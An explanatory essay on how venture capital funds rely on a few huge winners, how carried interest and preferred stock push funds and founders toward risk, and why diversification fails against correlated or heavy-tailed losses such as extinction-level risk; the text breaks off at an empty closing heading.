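# Venture capital's portfolio logic and the risk of human extinction

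## How venture funds work and how uneven their returns are

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) reports that under a quarter of one percent of new businesses receive it, yet venture-backed companies accounted for 47% of stock-market flotations between 1995 and 2018. Amazon, Apple and Google all raised venture capital early on. Many other venture-backed companies fail outright, and investors expect this when they buy in.

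A bet that will probably fail can still be a good one. Suppose a startup has one chance in ten of returning thirty times the investor's money and nine chances in ten of returning nothing. On average, the investor gets back three dollars for every dollar invested. An investor who makes thirty independent bets like this has only about a 4% chance of seeing all of them fail. This reasoning holds only if a failure costs no more than the stake and someone is left to collect on the winners. A bet whose failure could kill everyone, including the investor, doesn't meet these conditions.

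### One dollar from a pension fund and back

A venture firm raises a fund from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. These institutions, called limited partners, can lose no more than they commit. The firm, as general partner, chooses the companies and manages the fund. Reaction Wheel's blog essay *Power Laws in Venture* uses a typical fund life of ten years, in which the manager invests during the first two or three years and then waits for the companies to be worth selling.

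Say a pension fund commits one dollar. The general partner calls for it in instalments, typically a third a year for three years according to AngelList's *The Fund Benchmarks Report 2025* (2026), which covers the roughly one thousand mostly small funds on AngelList's investment platform. The general partner takes a management fee out of that dollar, usually 2% or more a year according to Othman's *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020). At 2% of the committed dollar for ten years, the fee comes to 20 cents, which leaves 80 cents for companies. The typical AngelList fund holds 16 companies, so each gets 5 cents.

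The fund receives preferred stock in return. This stock carries a liquidation preference, which is the right to be paid first when the company is sold or wound up, usually an amount equal to the original investment. If a fund puts $5 million into a startup for a fifth of the shares and the company sells for $8 million, the fund takes its $5 million and the other shareholders divide the remaining $3 million. If the company sells for $500 million, the fund converts its preferred shares into ordinary ones and takes a fifth, or $100 million. The preference limits the fund's losses in a poor sale, but it is worth nothing if the company has nothing left to divide. Venture investors also invest in stages, providing enough money for the next twelve to twenty-four months, and they have no duty to invest again if the company disappoints.

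Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a startup's product injures people and the company cannot pay the damages, the victims cannot collect the rest from the venture fund, let alone from the pension fund that invested in it, except in rare cases such as fraud.

Suppose ten of the sixteen companies return nothing, five return their 5 cents, and one returns 45 times its 5 cents. The fund collects $2.50. The pension fund gets its dollar back, and the general partner keeps 20% of the $1.50 profit, or 30 cents, as carried interest. The pension fund ends with $2.20. Without the one winner, the fund would have collected 25 cents. The general partner would have earned no carried interest, but it would have kept its fees and lost only whatever money of its own it had invested. Among AngelList funds whose managers invest alongside their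 limited partners, the median stake is 4%. Carried interest therefore works much like a stock option, whose holder gains if the price rises and owes nothing if it falls.

### Losses that average out and losses that do not

Ten failures out of sixteen did not harm the pension fund because they had separate causes. Diversifiable risk is risk specific to one holding, and it averages out across many separate holdings. If a cultured meat company discovers that it cannot grow the cells cheaply, that does not affect a fusion company in the same portfolio. Founders are worse placed because, as Broughman and Wansley point out, they have put much of their savings and working life into one company and cannot spread the risk.

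Shared risk affects many or all holdings at once, so adding holdings does not remove it. The turn in startup valuations in 2022 is an example. AngelList tracked the median fund started in each year from 2017 to 2020. Although the funds held different companies, their values all rose sharply around 2021 and flattened from early 2022. A pension fund that had spread its money across all four years would have gone through the same rise and stall with each investment. Funds that concentrate on one industry, as many now do with AI, take on more of this risk.

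A terminal loss leaves no investor, portfolio or later bet. The relevant case here is human extinction, for instance through a pandemic that nobody survives. The pension fund still had its other assets after 2022 and could commit money to the next year's funds. Such a pandemic would leave no pension fund, no pensioners and no later winner to offset the loss, so neither a larger portfolio nor a longer wait would help.

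### How much of the return comes from a few companies

Venture funds rarely publish results for individual investments, and the figures investors most often quote come from a single limited partner, Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. Horsley Bridge gave aggregated, anonymous records to Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who reported in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (2015) that about 6% of investments, representing 4.5% of the dollars, generated about 60% of the total returns. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) cites the same split for more than 7,000 Horsley Bridge investments made between 1985 and 2014, and describes the 6% as those that returned at least ten times their cost.

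If "returns" means money paid back, and if the whole pool doubled its money, the winning 6% returned about 27 times what they cost, and the rest together returned about 84 cents on the dollar.

Dixon also sorted the funds by performance. Investments that returned more than ten times their cost averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great funds. Bad funds lose money on many investments, good funds on fewer, and great funds on more than the good ones. A high failure rate does not by itself indicate quality, since the worst funds have one too. But a fund can lose often and still be among the best performers if its few winners are large enough. Horsley Bridge picked these funds with care, so its record may not match that of venture capital as a whole.

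The pattern resembles a power law, a distribution in which a few very large outcomes make up most of the total. The density of outcomes of size x is proportional to x^(-a), where a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means more extreme outcomes. The mean is finite only if a exceeds 2, and the variance only if a exceeds 3. Some writers instead use the share of outcomes larger than x, which falls as x^(-(a-1)), so readers need to add 1 to those exponents before comparing them with the ones below. Of 1,000 investments that have each returned at least ten times their cost, about 50 would have returned at least a hundred times their cost at an exponent of 2.3, and about 126 at an exponent of 1.9.

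### AngelList's estimate and the case for buying everything

Othman, a data scientist working for AngelList, estimated the exponent from 1,808 investments made through the platform before the companies' Series C, usually the third large funding round. Each investment was at least a year old in June 2019 and had either been sold or changed in value. He fitted a power law only to the investments that showed a gain, because the losing ones do not follow one. He compared it with a log-normal curve, which arises when a company's value moves by many small random percentages. The log-normal curve matched the data up to about ten times cost but underestimated how often larger returns occurred. AngelList's best investment had returned more than a hundred times its cost, which would be close to impossible under the log-normal. The power law fitted with an exponent of about 2.3.

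Othman then simulated managers who each picked ten of the 1,808 investments at random, and compared them with an investor who put the same amount into every one. That investor beat 66% of the managers before fees and 74% after fees on both sides. Most managers did worse because most sets of ten contained no enormous winner, while the full set contained all of them. The best of 50,000 random portfolios returned around 19 times its cost, and the most common result was a slight gain.

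These managers had no skill, so the exercise measures the effect of luck on a small portfolio. Before fees, their average result equals the market's. Buying everything improves the typical outcome but doesn't change the average, at least as long as the exponent is above 2.

*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) had made a stronger claim about the seed stage, when a company takes its first outside money. It advised investors to buy into every credible deal. In its simulations of ten-year investing periods, fewer than 10% of investors beat that policy, even when they had some skill. But Othman conceded in an interview with Kauffman Fellows, *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), that "credible" in the study meant seed deals on AngelList that had gone on to win, so the definition doesn't help an investor choosing deals today.

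Real portfolios show a similar pattern. Koh and Othman examined 10,665 investors on AngelList and found that those with five companies or fewer had a median annual return of zero, against 9.1% for those with more. Average returns also rose with the number of companies, which they took as a sign of an exponent below 2, though they acknowledge that better investors may make more bets. The evidence is also weaker because they averaged annual rates of return, and that average rises with diversification even when the mean is finite. Suppose each bet has an even chance of paying four times the stake or nothing after five years. A single bet returns either 32% a year or minus 100%, an average of minus 34%. A large number of these bets together double the money, which is 15% a year, although the average multiple is two in both cases. AngelList also manages a broad fund of the kind the study's findings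 support.

### What an infinite mean implies for a finite fund

Whether the exponent is above or below 2 determines whether the largest winner grows more slowly or faster than the portfolio. Reaction Wheel gives the rule that the largest of n draws from a power law with exponent a is roughly n^(1/(a-1)). With an exponent of 1.9, the best of ten successful companies returns about 13 times its cost and the best of a hundred about 167 times. The top result grows faster than the portfolio and raises the average, which never settles. This is what it means for a power law with an exponent below 2 to have an infinite mean. With an exponent of 2.3, the best result rises only from about 6 times cost to about 35 times, more slowly than the portfolio grows, so the average settles.

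A simple model explains why venture returns should have an exponent near 2. If companies grow at a steady rate g, and the time until sale varies at random, following an exponential distribution with an average of i years, their sale values follow a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(gi). Reaction Wheel assumes growth of 26% a year, continuously compounded, and an average wait of four years, which gives an exponent of 1.96. Faster growth or a longer wait makes the tail heavier. The effect of waiting time may reconcile AngelList's two results. The 2019 study's exponent, which was below 2, came from a theoretical model of company growth fitted to AngelList's data, and Othman told Kauffman Fellows that it appears only after a little over five years of a company's life. The 2020 exponent of 2.3 came from a sample that included investments only one year old.

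The data don't show whether the true value is above or below 2. Reaction Wheel collects estimates for venture funds and similar investments that range from 1.68 to 2.27, several of them read off summary charts with an error of 0.1 to 0.2.

An infinite mean matters less to an actual fund than it might seem, because no company can be worth more than the world economy and no fund makes infinitely many investments. Taken literally, it implies that any early-stage investment is worth making at any price, which Othman himself calls unsettling. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits several samples, including AngelList's and Horsley Bridge's, with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times cost. It criticizes its own fit for allowing unlimited returns, when the largest in practice have been 50 to 1,000 times cost. (Othman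 puts the return on Peter Thiel's early stake in Facebook higher still, at about 2,200 times.) The fitted curve has a theoretical mean of about 7.4 times cost. Counting every return above 1,000 as exactly 1,000 lowers the mean to about 2.6, and capping returns at 50 lowers it to 1.9. Nearly two thirds of the theoretical mean comes from returns above 1,000 times cost, which almost no fund will ever see.

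Even with the cap, missing the best company costs far more than backing several bad ones. It is less clear whether anyone can reliably find that company. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) used funding records for 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors to rebuild each investor's portfolio a thousand times with random deals from the same year, industry and region. Real portfolios had slightly fewer very poor outcomes than the random ones, but the two were indistinguishable at the top. The test is limited because the researchers had no valuations. They measured success by the size of a company's next funding round relative to its last, which doesn't capture the eventual sale, where a hundredfold return would appear.

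### Returns up to 2026

Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) pools 2,836 US venture funds and gives annual returns up to March 31, 2026, after fees and carried interest. For comparison, it also shows what the same payments, made on the same dates, would have earned in public shares.

| Period | US venture capital | Nasdaq Composite | Russell 2000 (smaller US companies) |
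|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26.1% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 5 years | 7.4% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | 16.0% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| 20 years | 13.0% | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| 25 years | 9.0% | 12.1% | 9.0% |

Venture funds' pooled returns have done well against small-company stocks over ten and twenty years, but have roughly matched or trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq over periods longer than a year. Pooled returns include the best funds, which most limited partners do not hold. Returns are skewed among funds, as they are among companies. For funds begun in 2019, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) puts the median at 1.33 times the money paid in and the top tenth at 3.01 times or more.

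Most of this value exists on paper. A dollar spread across every AngelList fund would have been worth $2.08 at the end of 2025, of which 19 cents had been returned in cash. The platform has hosted funds only since 2013, little more than one fund's lifetime. AngelList generally values a company at the price of its latest funding round, and a company that has raised nothing since the fund invested may stay at cost until someone marks it down. The databases also disagree about the newest funds. *What the Q2 2026 PitchBook data means*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, puts the median below cost, while AngelList's median is just above it.

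Venture funds in general have been slow to return cash. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026), which covers 2,775 funds through the end of March, found that fewer than a fifth of those started in 2017 and 2018 had returned what their limited partners paid in. In AngelList data through July 1, 2026, reported in Othman's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026), the median 2021 fund stood at 1.12 times the money paid in. That was an improvement on February, when AngelList thought 2021 might be the first year since 2000 whose typical fund lost money. The median 2017 fund had lost about a quarter of its early 2022 peak value and, after nine years, had returned 34 cents of each dollar paid in.

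## Why a fund prefers the riskier company

A hypothetical $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Each company has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the stake, or $300 million, and otherwise returns nothing. The companies succeed or fail independently, and the fund charges no management fees, so the whole $100 million is invested. Broughman and Wansley use nearly the same numbers to describe a very successful fund, in which nineteen of twenty startups fail and the other returns sixty times its cost.

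On average, one of the 20 companies succeeds and the fund collects $300 million, or 3 times its money. The actual result varies widely, and the chance that all 20 companies fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Winning companies | Chance | Fund collects | Carried interest (20% of profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | 37.7% | $300 million | $40 million |
| 2 | 18.9% | $600 million | $100 million |
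| 3 or more | 7.5% | $900 million or more | $160 million or more |

If the fund instead puts $1 million into each of 100 such companies, a winner returns $60 million and the fund's average return is still $300 million, but the chance that every company fails drops to about 0.6%. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically are from the average, is 13 times the money invested for a single company, 2.9 times for 20 companies and 1.3 times for 100. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies.

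Spreading money this way changes which companies are worth backing. A safer company might have an even chance of returning 4 times the stake and otherwise return nothing. Someone putting all her savings into one company would probably choose it over a company that fails 19 times in 20. But 20 of the safer companies would return $200 million on average, against $300 million from 20 of the riskier ones, and a fund with many holdings can base its choice on the average.

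The cap on losses also matters, because a wider spread of outcomes can increase the fund's gains without increasing the most it can lose. Suppose a founder can switch to a plan that lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4% but raises the payoff from $300 million to $450 million. The fund's average payoff from that company rises from $15 million to $18 million, and a failure still costs it $5 million. The fund's calculation stays the same even if the new plan means that a failed company leaves $50 million in unpaid debts instead of $1 million.

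### The manager's option on the fund

The general partner has a further reason to like risk. Its expected carried interest from the 20 risky companies is about $47 million. A fund certain to return 3 times its money would earn a profit of $200 million and pay the general partner $40 million. Both funds collect $300 million on average, so the extra $7 million comes out of the limited partners' share.

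The fund's preference for the riskier company comes from the losses that the general partner doesn't bear. If the general partner had to pay back 20% of losses as well, it would owe $20 million in the 36% of cases where all the companies fail. Being excused from that payment is worth about $7 million. Carried interest works like an option with an exercise price of $100 million, the sum the limited partners put in, and options become more valuable as the range of outcomes widens.

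A general partner who cared only about expected carried interest would therefore accept a gamble that lowered the fund's expected return. If each winner returned $265 million instead of $300 million, the risky fund would collect $35 million less on average than the safe one, but the general partner's expected carried interest would still be slightly higher. Broughman and Wansley cite a lawsuit over the software company Good Technology as a possible example. Ordinary shareholders claimed that venture investors on the board had refused to take the company public because doing so would not have earned them carried interest, and had exposed it to further risk while they waited for a better sale that never came.

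Most managers do care about risk, however. They have one career, and a fund without a winner makes the next fund hard to raise. Suppose a manager has no other wealth and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her money, so that four times the money makes her only twice as satisfied. She would value the carried interest from the 20 risky companies about as much as a guaranteed $28 million, and would prefer the safe fund's $40 million. With 100 companies, the average carried interest falls to about $40 million, because a loss on the whole fund becomes rare and the option loses most of its extra value. But she would now value it about as much as a guaranteed $35 million, so holding more companies makes the gamble much easier for a cautious manager to accept.

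### Whether funds that spread more take more risk

In *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity* (2013), Michael Ewens, Charles Jones and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that venture funds bearing more diversifiable risk earned higher returns. Standard finance theory predicts no such reward, because investors could remove that risk by holding more assets. They sorted funds by how much risk remained after allowing for movements in the wider market. According to the figures that Broughman and Wansley quote, the riskiest quartile had an alpha of 2.55% per quarter, meaning it returned that much more than an asset pricing model predicted. The least risky quartile had an alpha of -1.6%. Compounded over a year, these are about 11% above the prediction and 6% below it. A plausible reason is that managers who can hold only a couple of dozen companies cannot remove the risk,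 so they pay less for riskier companies.

Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher (2017), in *Diversification, Risk, and Returns in Venture Capital*, proposed that a manager who invests across many industries, or across both young and mature companies, has less to fear from any one failure and so picks riskier companies with higher expected returns. They tested this on 308 funds that had invested in 10,131 companies. Funds spread across more industries held more high-tech companies, and funds spread across more stages of development held more early-stage ones.

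The more diversified funds also earned more. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversification across industries was associated with an annual return 3.8 percentage points higher, though the statistical evidence was weak. For diversification across stages, the return was 3.3 points higher and the evidence was stronger. The average fund in the sample returned 35.5% a year before fees. The pattern held only for experienced venture firms, and expanding into unfamiliar industries could lower returns. When Buchner and colleagues controlled for the risk a fund could have expected at the outset, the link between diversification and returns disappeared, as would be expected if risk explains it.

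Both studies rely partly on risk measured after the fact, which can mislead when a few winners dominate returns. In the 20-company example, every fund makes identical bets. A fund with no winner loses everything and shows no variation among its companies, while a fund with two winners earns a high return and shows wide variation. Someone comparing the two afterwards would conclude that the riskier fund had earned more, although both had taken the same risk. The evidence on which companies the diversified funds chose does not have this problem.

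*All Eggs in One Basket* (Celik Katreniak, Khazanov and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation, arguing that spreading a fixed budget can increase a portfolio's risk if money raises a company's chance of success. In the paper's example, each dollar put into a project adds one percentage point to its chance of paying $150. An investor who puts $80 into one project has an 80% chance of $150. If she puts $40 into each of two projects, she has a 16% chance of $300, a 48% chance of $150 and a 36% chance of nothing. The average payout is $120 either way, but splitting the money raises her chance of getting nothing from 20% to 36%.

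The same change would undo the benefit of holding 100 companies in the running example. Suppose cutting the stake from $5 million to $1 million also cut the chance of success from 5% to 1%, while a winner still paid $300 million. The fund's average would remain $300 million, but the chance of no winner would be about 37%, no better than with 20 companies. Celik Katreniak and colleagues think this assumption fits young companies best, because money put into a mature company is more likely to increase the size of a success than its probability.

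They expect cautious managers to hold too few companies, in which case more diversified funds would also perform better. Higher returns among diversified funds therefore can't show which account is right. Whether diversified funds earn higher returns is also disputed. A 2009 study they review found that specialized funds had more successful sales and public offerings than highly diversified ones.

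### How the preference reaches the founder

A fund that relies on enormous winners has little use for a company that merely does well. The translation software company Trados is an example. In late 2004, under a new chief executive, Trados made a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million. When he asked for $4 million to expand into a neighbouring market, the venture investors on the board showed little interest. One of them, from the firm Sequoia, told his partners that he was spending little time on the company and wanted to sell it. The likely price was about $60 million, of which $57.9 million would go to the investors under their liquidation preferences.

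Founders see such a company differently, because they cannot spread their risk. The law professors Broughman and Wansley cite a finding that about three quarters of founders receive nothing when their company is sold or closed. A founder with a modest but secure business has good reason to protect it. Broughman and Wansley built a model to show how investors persuade her to gamble instead.

The model begins with a founder who owns all of a startup and has no other wealth. She needs $20 million, which investors provide in two rounds of $10 million. After the first round she chooses a strategy. The cautious one leads to a company worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, all equally likely, for an average of $33 million. The risky one has a 50% chance of leading to a worthless company, a 25% chance of one worth $50 million and a 25% chance of one worth $150 million, for an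 average of $50 million. Some of the uncertainty clears up before the second round and the rest after it. The contract can't specify her strategy, because nobody can describe it precisely enough in advance.

The founder's satisfaction, like the manager's above, grows with the square root of her wealth. If the investors buy ordinary shares like hers, she chooses the cautious strategy, which pays her something in every case. Investors can change her mind by buying participating preferred stock, whose holders first take back the $20 million they invested and then share in whatever remains. A sale at $12 million or $20 million now leaves the founder with nothing, so the cautious strategy no longer protects her and she chooses the risky one. Her shares now work like an option with the investors' $20 million as the exercise price.

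The option can also lead the founder to choose the risky strategy when the cautious one is worth more. If the risky strategy's two good outcomes were $34 million and $94 million, its average would fall to $32 million, less than the cautious strategy is worth. With the second round priced as in the model, she would still choose the risky one.

Preferred stock makes the founder willing to gamble, but it doesn't compensate her for the risk. In the model, many investors compete for few good startups, so they only break even on average and she keeps the surplus. On these terms she has a half chance of receiving nothing, a quarter chance of about $17 million and a quarter chance of about $103 million, for an average of $30 million. Because she dislikes risk, she values this about as much as $12.75 million for certain.

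She can choose between two kinds of investor. A monitor takes enough control to replace her at the second round if the company has started badly, which raises its value by 10%. A founder-friendly investor has a reputation for leaving founders in charge. Running the company is worth another $2 million to her, and she loses that if a monitor replaces her. A founder-friendly investor can also arrange an early share sale, in which someone buys part of her holding before the company itself is sold.

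| Deal | Founder's average payout | Value to her after allowing for risk and the pleasure of running the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares, monitor | $13.9 million | $12.77 million |
| Ordinary shares, founder-friendly | $13 million | $12.71 million |
| Preferred stock, monitor | $31.25 million | $14.70 million |
| Preferred stock, founder-friendly | $30 million | $14.74 million |
| Preferred stock, founder-friendly, with a $2 million early share sale | $30 million | $17.20 million |

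Without the early sale, the founder-friendly investor and the monitor are almost equally attractive, because Broughman and Wansley chose numbers to make the choice close. The early sale happens only if the company has started well, and at a fair price. It leaves the founder's average payout unchanged but gives her $2 million in a case where she might otherwise have ended with nothing. The sale is worth nearly $2.5 million to her and, on average, costs the investor nothing. The investor can see by the second round which strategy she chose, so it can reserve the early sale for founders who took the risk.

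Job security and soft landings work in a similar way. A soft landing usually means that a larger company buys a failing startup mainly to hire its staff, or that the investors find the founder another job. No contract enforces these promises, so founders have to rely on the investor's reputation for keeping them.

The result depends on the assumptions. A more fearful founder might prefer to sell ordinary shares, or not start the company at all. Participating preferred stock has become less common since 2008. Convertible preferred stock, whose holders must choose between their preference and a share of the whole, can encourage caution when the company's likely value is near the point where they would convert. Broughman and Wansley think this matters little in practice, because under either kind the founder gets nothing in a poor sale and does best in a very large one. They also accept that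 a founder who has already cashed out may work less hard, which the model leaves out.

### The older view of investors as monitors

The model conflicts with an account of venture capital that dates to the economist William Sahlman's work in 1990. In that account, investors know less about the company than its founders do, and the founders may slack off or spend the money on perks once they have it. Paying founders in shares, releasing money in stages and taking board seats all help with both problems. Preferred stock helps investors select good founders, because only someone confident of success would agree to be paid last. Sahlman and the legal scholar Ronald Gilson worried that founders with option-like shares would take too much risk, but they expected investors on the board to restrain them.

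Broughman and Wansley think this gets the parties' attitudes to risk backwards. They point to signs that investors have given up much of their control. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startups whose boards venture investors controlled after the Series A round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives had lost the job within forty months, but among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. The two samples differ, but the gap is large, and it is puzzling because other research has found that replacing founders improves results.

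The usual explanation is competition. Far more money has flowed into venture funds, and investors who insist on control may lose deals to those who don't. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, has said that his peers neglect governance for fear of missing the next big company. The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, who helped develop the monitoring account, object that if oversight makes companies more valuable, investors could keep it and compete by paying more for the shares.

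Broughman and Wansley argue that early cash or a secure job can be worth more to a founder than it costs the investor. A higher price leaves her with a larger share of a very risky company, and she values each extra dollar of expected payout at well under a dollar. The two cite evidence that founders accept lower prices from venture firms with better reputations, though those firms may not be known for treating founders well.

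Other explanations don't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Renting computing power has made software companies cheaper to start, so some investors make many small investments and closely monitor only the ones that do well. Companies also stay private longer and collect more investors, who may disagree about how to supervise the management. Broughman and Wansley accept that several of these causes may operate together. Their evidence doesn't distinguish well between the causes, since an investor desperate to win a deal would offer many of the same favours. Early share sales that persuade a founder to turn down a takeover are better evidence for their view. A founder often loses her job in a takeover, so one who wants to accept is probably trying to escape the risk.

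### What the risk-taking has looked like

Outsiders rarely hear what investors tell founders in private, so Broughman and Wansley rely on public advice and on patterns across companies. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and partner at the venture firm Greylock, advises startups to grow very fast and ignore problems that will not kill the company soon. Parker Conrad, the chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits, planned to have 20 sales staff by the end of 2014. By Conrad's account, an investor on his board told him to aim for 100. Zenefits later let unlicensed staff sell insurance, including in Washington state, where doing so is a felony.

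Some startups expand while losing money on every sale. A company living on bank loans could hardly do this, because each sale would leave it less able to pay the interest. The losses are useful to a venture investor because they make a modest profit worth less to the founder, who must aim for a very large success to recover them, and because they keep her dependent on the next round of funding. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI, complained in a 2015 essay that many such companies could not explain how they would ever make money on a sale.

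Other companies have built a business on breaking a rule and hoping that customers would get it changed. Uber defied local taxi regulations and Airbnb ignored limits on short-term rentals, and investors valued them at about $76 billion and $101 billion respectively on their first days of public trading. Aereo, which let people watch broadcast television over the internet, tried something similar, lost in the US Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. A fund that held all three would have done extremely well, but Aereo's founder had no stake in the other two to offset the loss.

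Founders can make large sums by selling shares early, however the company turns out. Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, took out about $700 million through share sales and loans before its planned stock market listing collapsed. Conrad sold $10 million of Zenefits shares months before the company's misconduct became public, though it is unclear whether the board knew about it when approving the sale. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of Series A and Series B deals included some early sale by founders.

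### Who gains and who pays

The case for this system is that it funds companies that more cautious investors would not. A bank that lent $5 million to one of the 20 companies would have only a one in twenty chance of being repaid, so it would have to demand $100 million in repayment to break even. Founders left to themselves would often be too cautious as well. In Broughman and Wansley's model, the cautious strategy is worth $17 million less on average, and Broughman and Wansley add that society may lose a great deal when risk deters people from starting companies. Venture funds pass the risk to pension funds and endowments, for which it is a small part of a large portfolio. If the companies that succeed bring useful products to market, people who never invested benefit too.

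It is hard to measure how much of this benefit venture capital creates. Celik Katreniak and colleagues cite research showing that venture-backed companies bring products to market much faster than comparable companies. They also cite a finding that companies backed by more experienced investors are more likely to go public, but acknowledge that these investors may simply choose better companies.

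Some high-risk strategies make money for investors mainly by taking it from someone else. Uber sold rides below cost for years in a price war with taxi companies and then with Lyft. Broughman and Wansley classify this as predatory pricing, which antitrust law forbids, and put Benchmark's return on Uber at $5.8 billion. Passengers got cheap rides in the meantime, so the investors' profit alone is not enough to tell whether the public gained.

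Suppose that each company that fails in the running example also does $20 million of damage to its customers and has nothing left to compensate them. The fund still pays $5 million for an average return of $15 million. But because 95% of the companies fail, the damage averages $19 million per company, so investors and customers together lose an average of $9 million on each one. The total would be positive only if each success gave the public more than $180 million in benefits beyond what the investors received. The fund has no financial reason to calculate either the combined loss or the public benefit needed to offset it.

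The cryptocurrency exchange FTX left outsiders with losses of this kind. Its venture investors, including Sequoia, took no board seats, and the company stole billions of dollars from its customers. Those customers had no part in the deal between the founder and the funds, and would not have shared in the profits if it had succeeded. Broughman and Wansley warn in *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, a short version of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that society in general may be left bearing such risks.

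Company law does little to prevent this. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many American startups, seldom second-guess a board's business strategy, and almost all Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for merely careless decisions. A shareholder who sues usually has to show that the directors were disloyal, which is difficult when the risky strategy may well have been the best one for the shares. Customers and competitors must rely on other laws, and their lawsuits may end too late to affect the investors. A rival suing over predatory pricing, for example, has to prove that the company was likely to recover its losses later, and even if the rival wins, the venture fund will probably have sold its shares by then.

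## Testing whether the holdings can fail together

The $100 million fund with 20 companies had a 36% chance of finding no winner, and spreading the money over 100 companies cut that chance to 0.6%. Both results depend on the companies succeeding or failing independently. If the companies rely on the same technology or the same few customers, the fund is less diversified than its list of holdings suggests.

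### How much correlation costs

Correlation measures how closely two investments move together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move in lockstep. Take n equal holdings, each with variance s² (the square of its standard deviation, s), and suppose every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum is n times s², plus a covariance of rs² for each of the n(n-1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

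s²[r + (1-r)/n]

The second term shrinks as the fund adds holdings, but the first stays the same. With 20 uncorrelated holdings, the standard deviation of the average is 0.22s. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.49s, and adding holdings cannot bring it below 0.45s (√0.2 × s). Twenty holdings correlated at 0.2 spread risk about as well as four independent ones, and a thousand would spread it no better than five.

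Suppose the 20 companies in the running example can succeed only if the market for their technology takes off. There is about a 21% chance of that, and if it happens, each company has a 24% chance of winning. Each company still has a 5% chance overall, and the fund still collects $300 million on average, but the correlation between companies is now 0.2. The chance of no winner rises from 36% to 79%. It would still be 79% with 100 companies, because none of them can succeed if the market doesn't take off.

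The general partner's expected carried interest also rises, from about $47 million to $56 million, because the fund's wins are now rarer but larger. A general partner who cared only about expected pay would have no reason to avoid shared risk, but the limited partners would.

Nobody knows r exactly. An estimate from calm years can be too low for a bad year, when holdings that used to move separately fall together.

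### When spreading losses makes things worse

A venture fund has capped losses and potentially enormous gains, whereas an insurer collects a fixed premium and may have to pay for an enormous loss. If the insurer's possible losses are extreme enough, spreading them makes it less safe, even when they are independent.

Suppose a liability costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than x million is 1/√x. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, so the average loss is infinite. An insurer with $100 million that takes on one such liability has a 10% chance of going bankrupt. If it instead takes a one-twentieth share in each of 20 such liabilities, it goes bankrupt when they total more than $2 billion. Each has a 2.2% chance of exceeding that amount alone, but the chance that at least one does is 36%. Spreading the risk more than triples the chance of bankruptcy. With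 an exponent of 2.5, the same change would reduce it from 0.1% to about 0.02%.

The economist Rustam Ibragimov proved a general version of this in *Portfolio Diversification and Value at Risk under Thick-Tailedness* (2009). Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. Ibragimov showed that, for a broad family of distributions, diversifying lowers value at risk when the tail exponent is above 2 and raises it when the exponent is below 2. The calculation is simplest for stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added together. If the exponent a is between 1 and 3, the average of n holdings is n^((2-a)/(a-1)) times as widely spread as a single holding. For 20 holdings, that factor is 0.37 at an exponent of 2.5, 1 at an exponent of 2 and 2.1 at an exponent of 1.8.

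Real losses have an upper limit, but a limit doesn't always restore the benefit of spreading risk. Ibragimov and Johan Walden showed in *The Limits of Diversification When Losses May Be Large* (2007) that adding risks can still do harm until the portfolio holds enough of them. If no liability in the insurer's example can cost more than $1 billion, the chance of bankruptcy is 10% with one liability, about 18% with equal shares of 20 and about 4% with equal shares of 100.

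Limited liability caps what a venture fund can lose on each company, but the public bears the losses beyond that cap, from many companies at once. If those losses have a heavy enough tail, spreading them across more companies does not protect the public.

Spreading risk can also make each investor safer while making it more likely that they all fail together. Suppose two insurers each hold $60 million in reserve and cover one risk, independent of the other's. Each risk has a 9% chance of costing $100 million and a 1% chance of costing $200 million. Separately, each insurer has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If they agree to split all losses equally, both survive a single $100 million loss, but both fail if either risk costs $200 million or if both cost $100 million. The agreement therefore lowers each insurer's chance of failing from 10% to 2.8%, but raises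 the chance that both fail from 1% to 2.8%. It does more harm than good if losing both insurers harms society more than ten times as much as losing one.

*Diversification Disasters* (2011), by Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Walden, develops this argument for banks and other financial institutions. Each institution protects itself by taking a share of everyone else's risks, so they all end up with similar portfolios and tend to collapse together. Society can be better off with less sharing than the institutions would choose, depending on how heavy-tailed the risks are and how much worse a mass failure is than scattered ones. A venture market in which many investors own pieces of the same few companies has a similar weakness.

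### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

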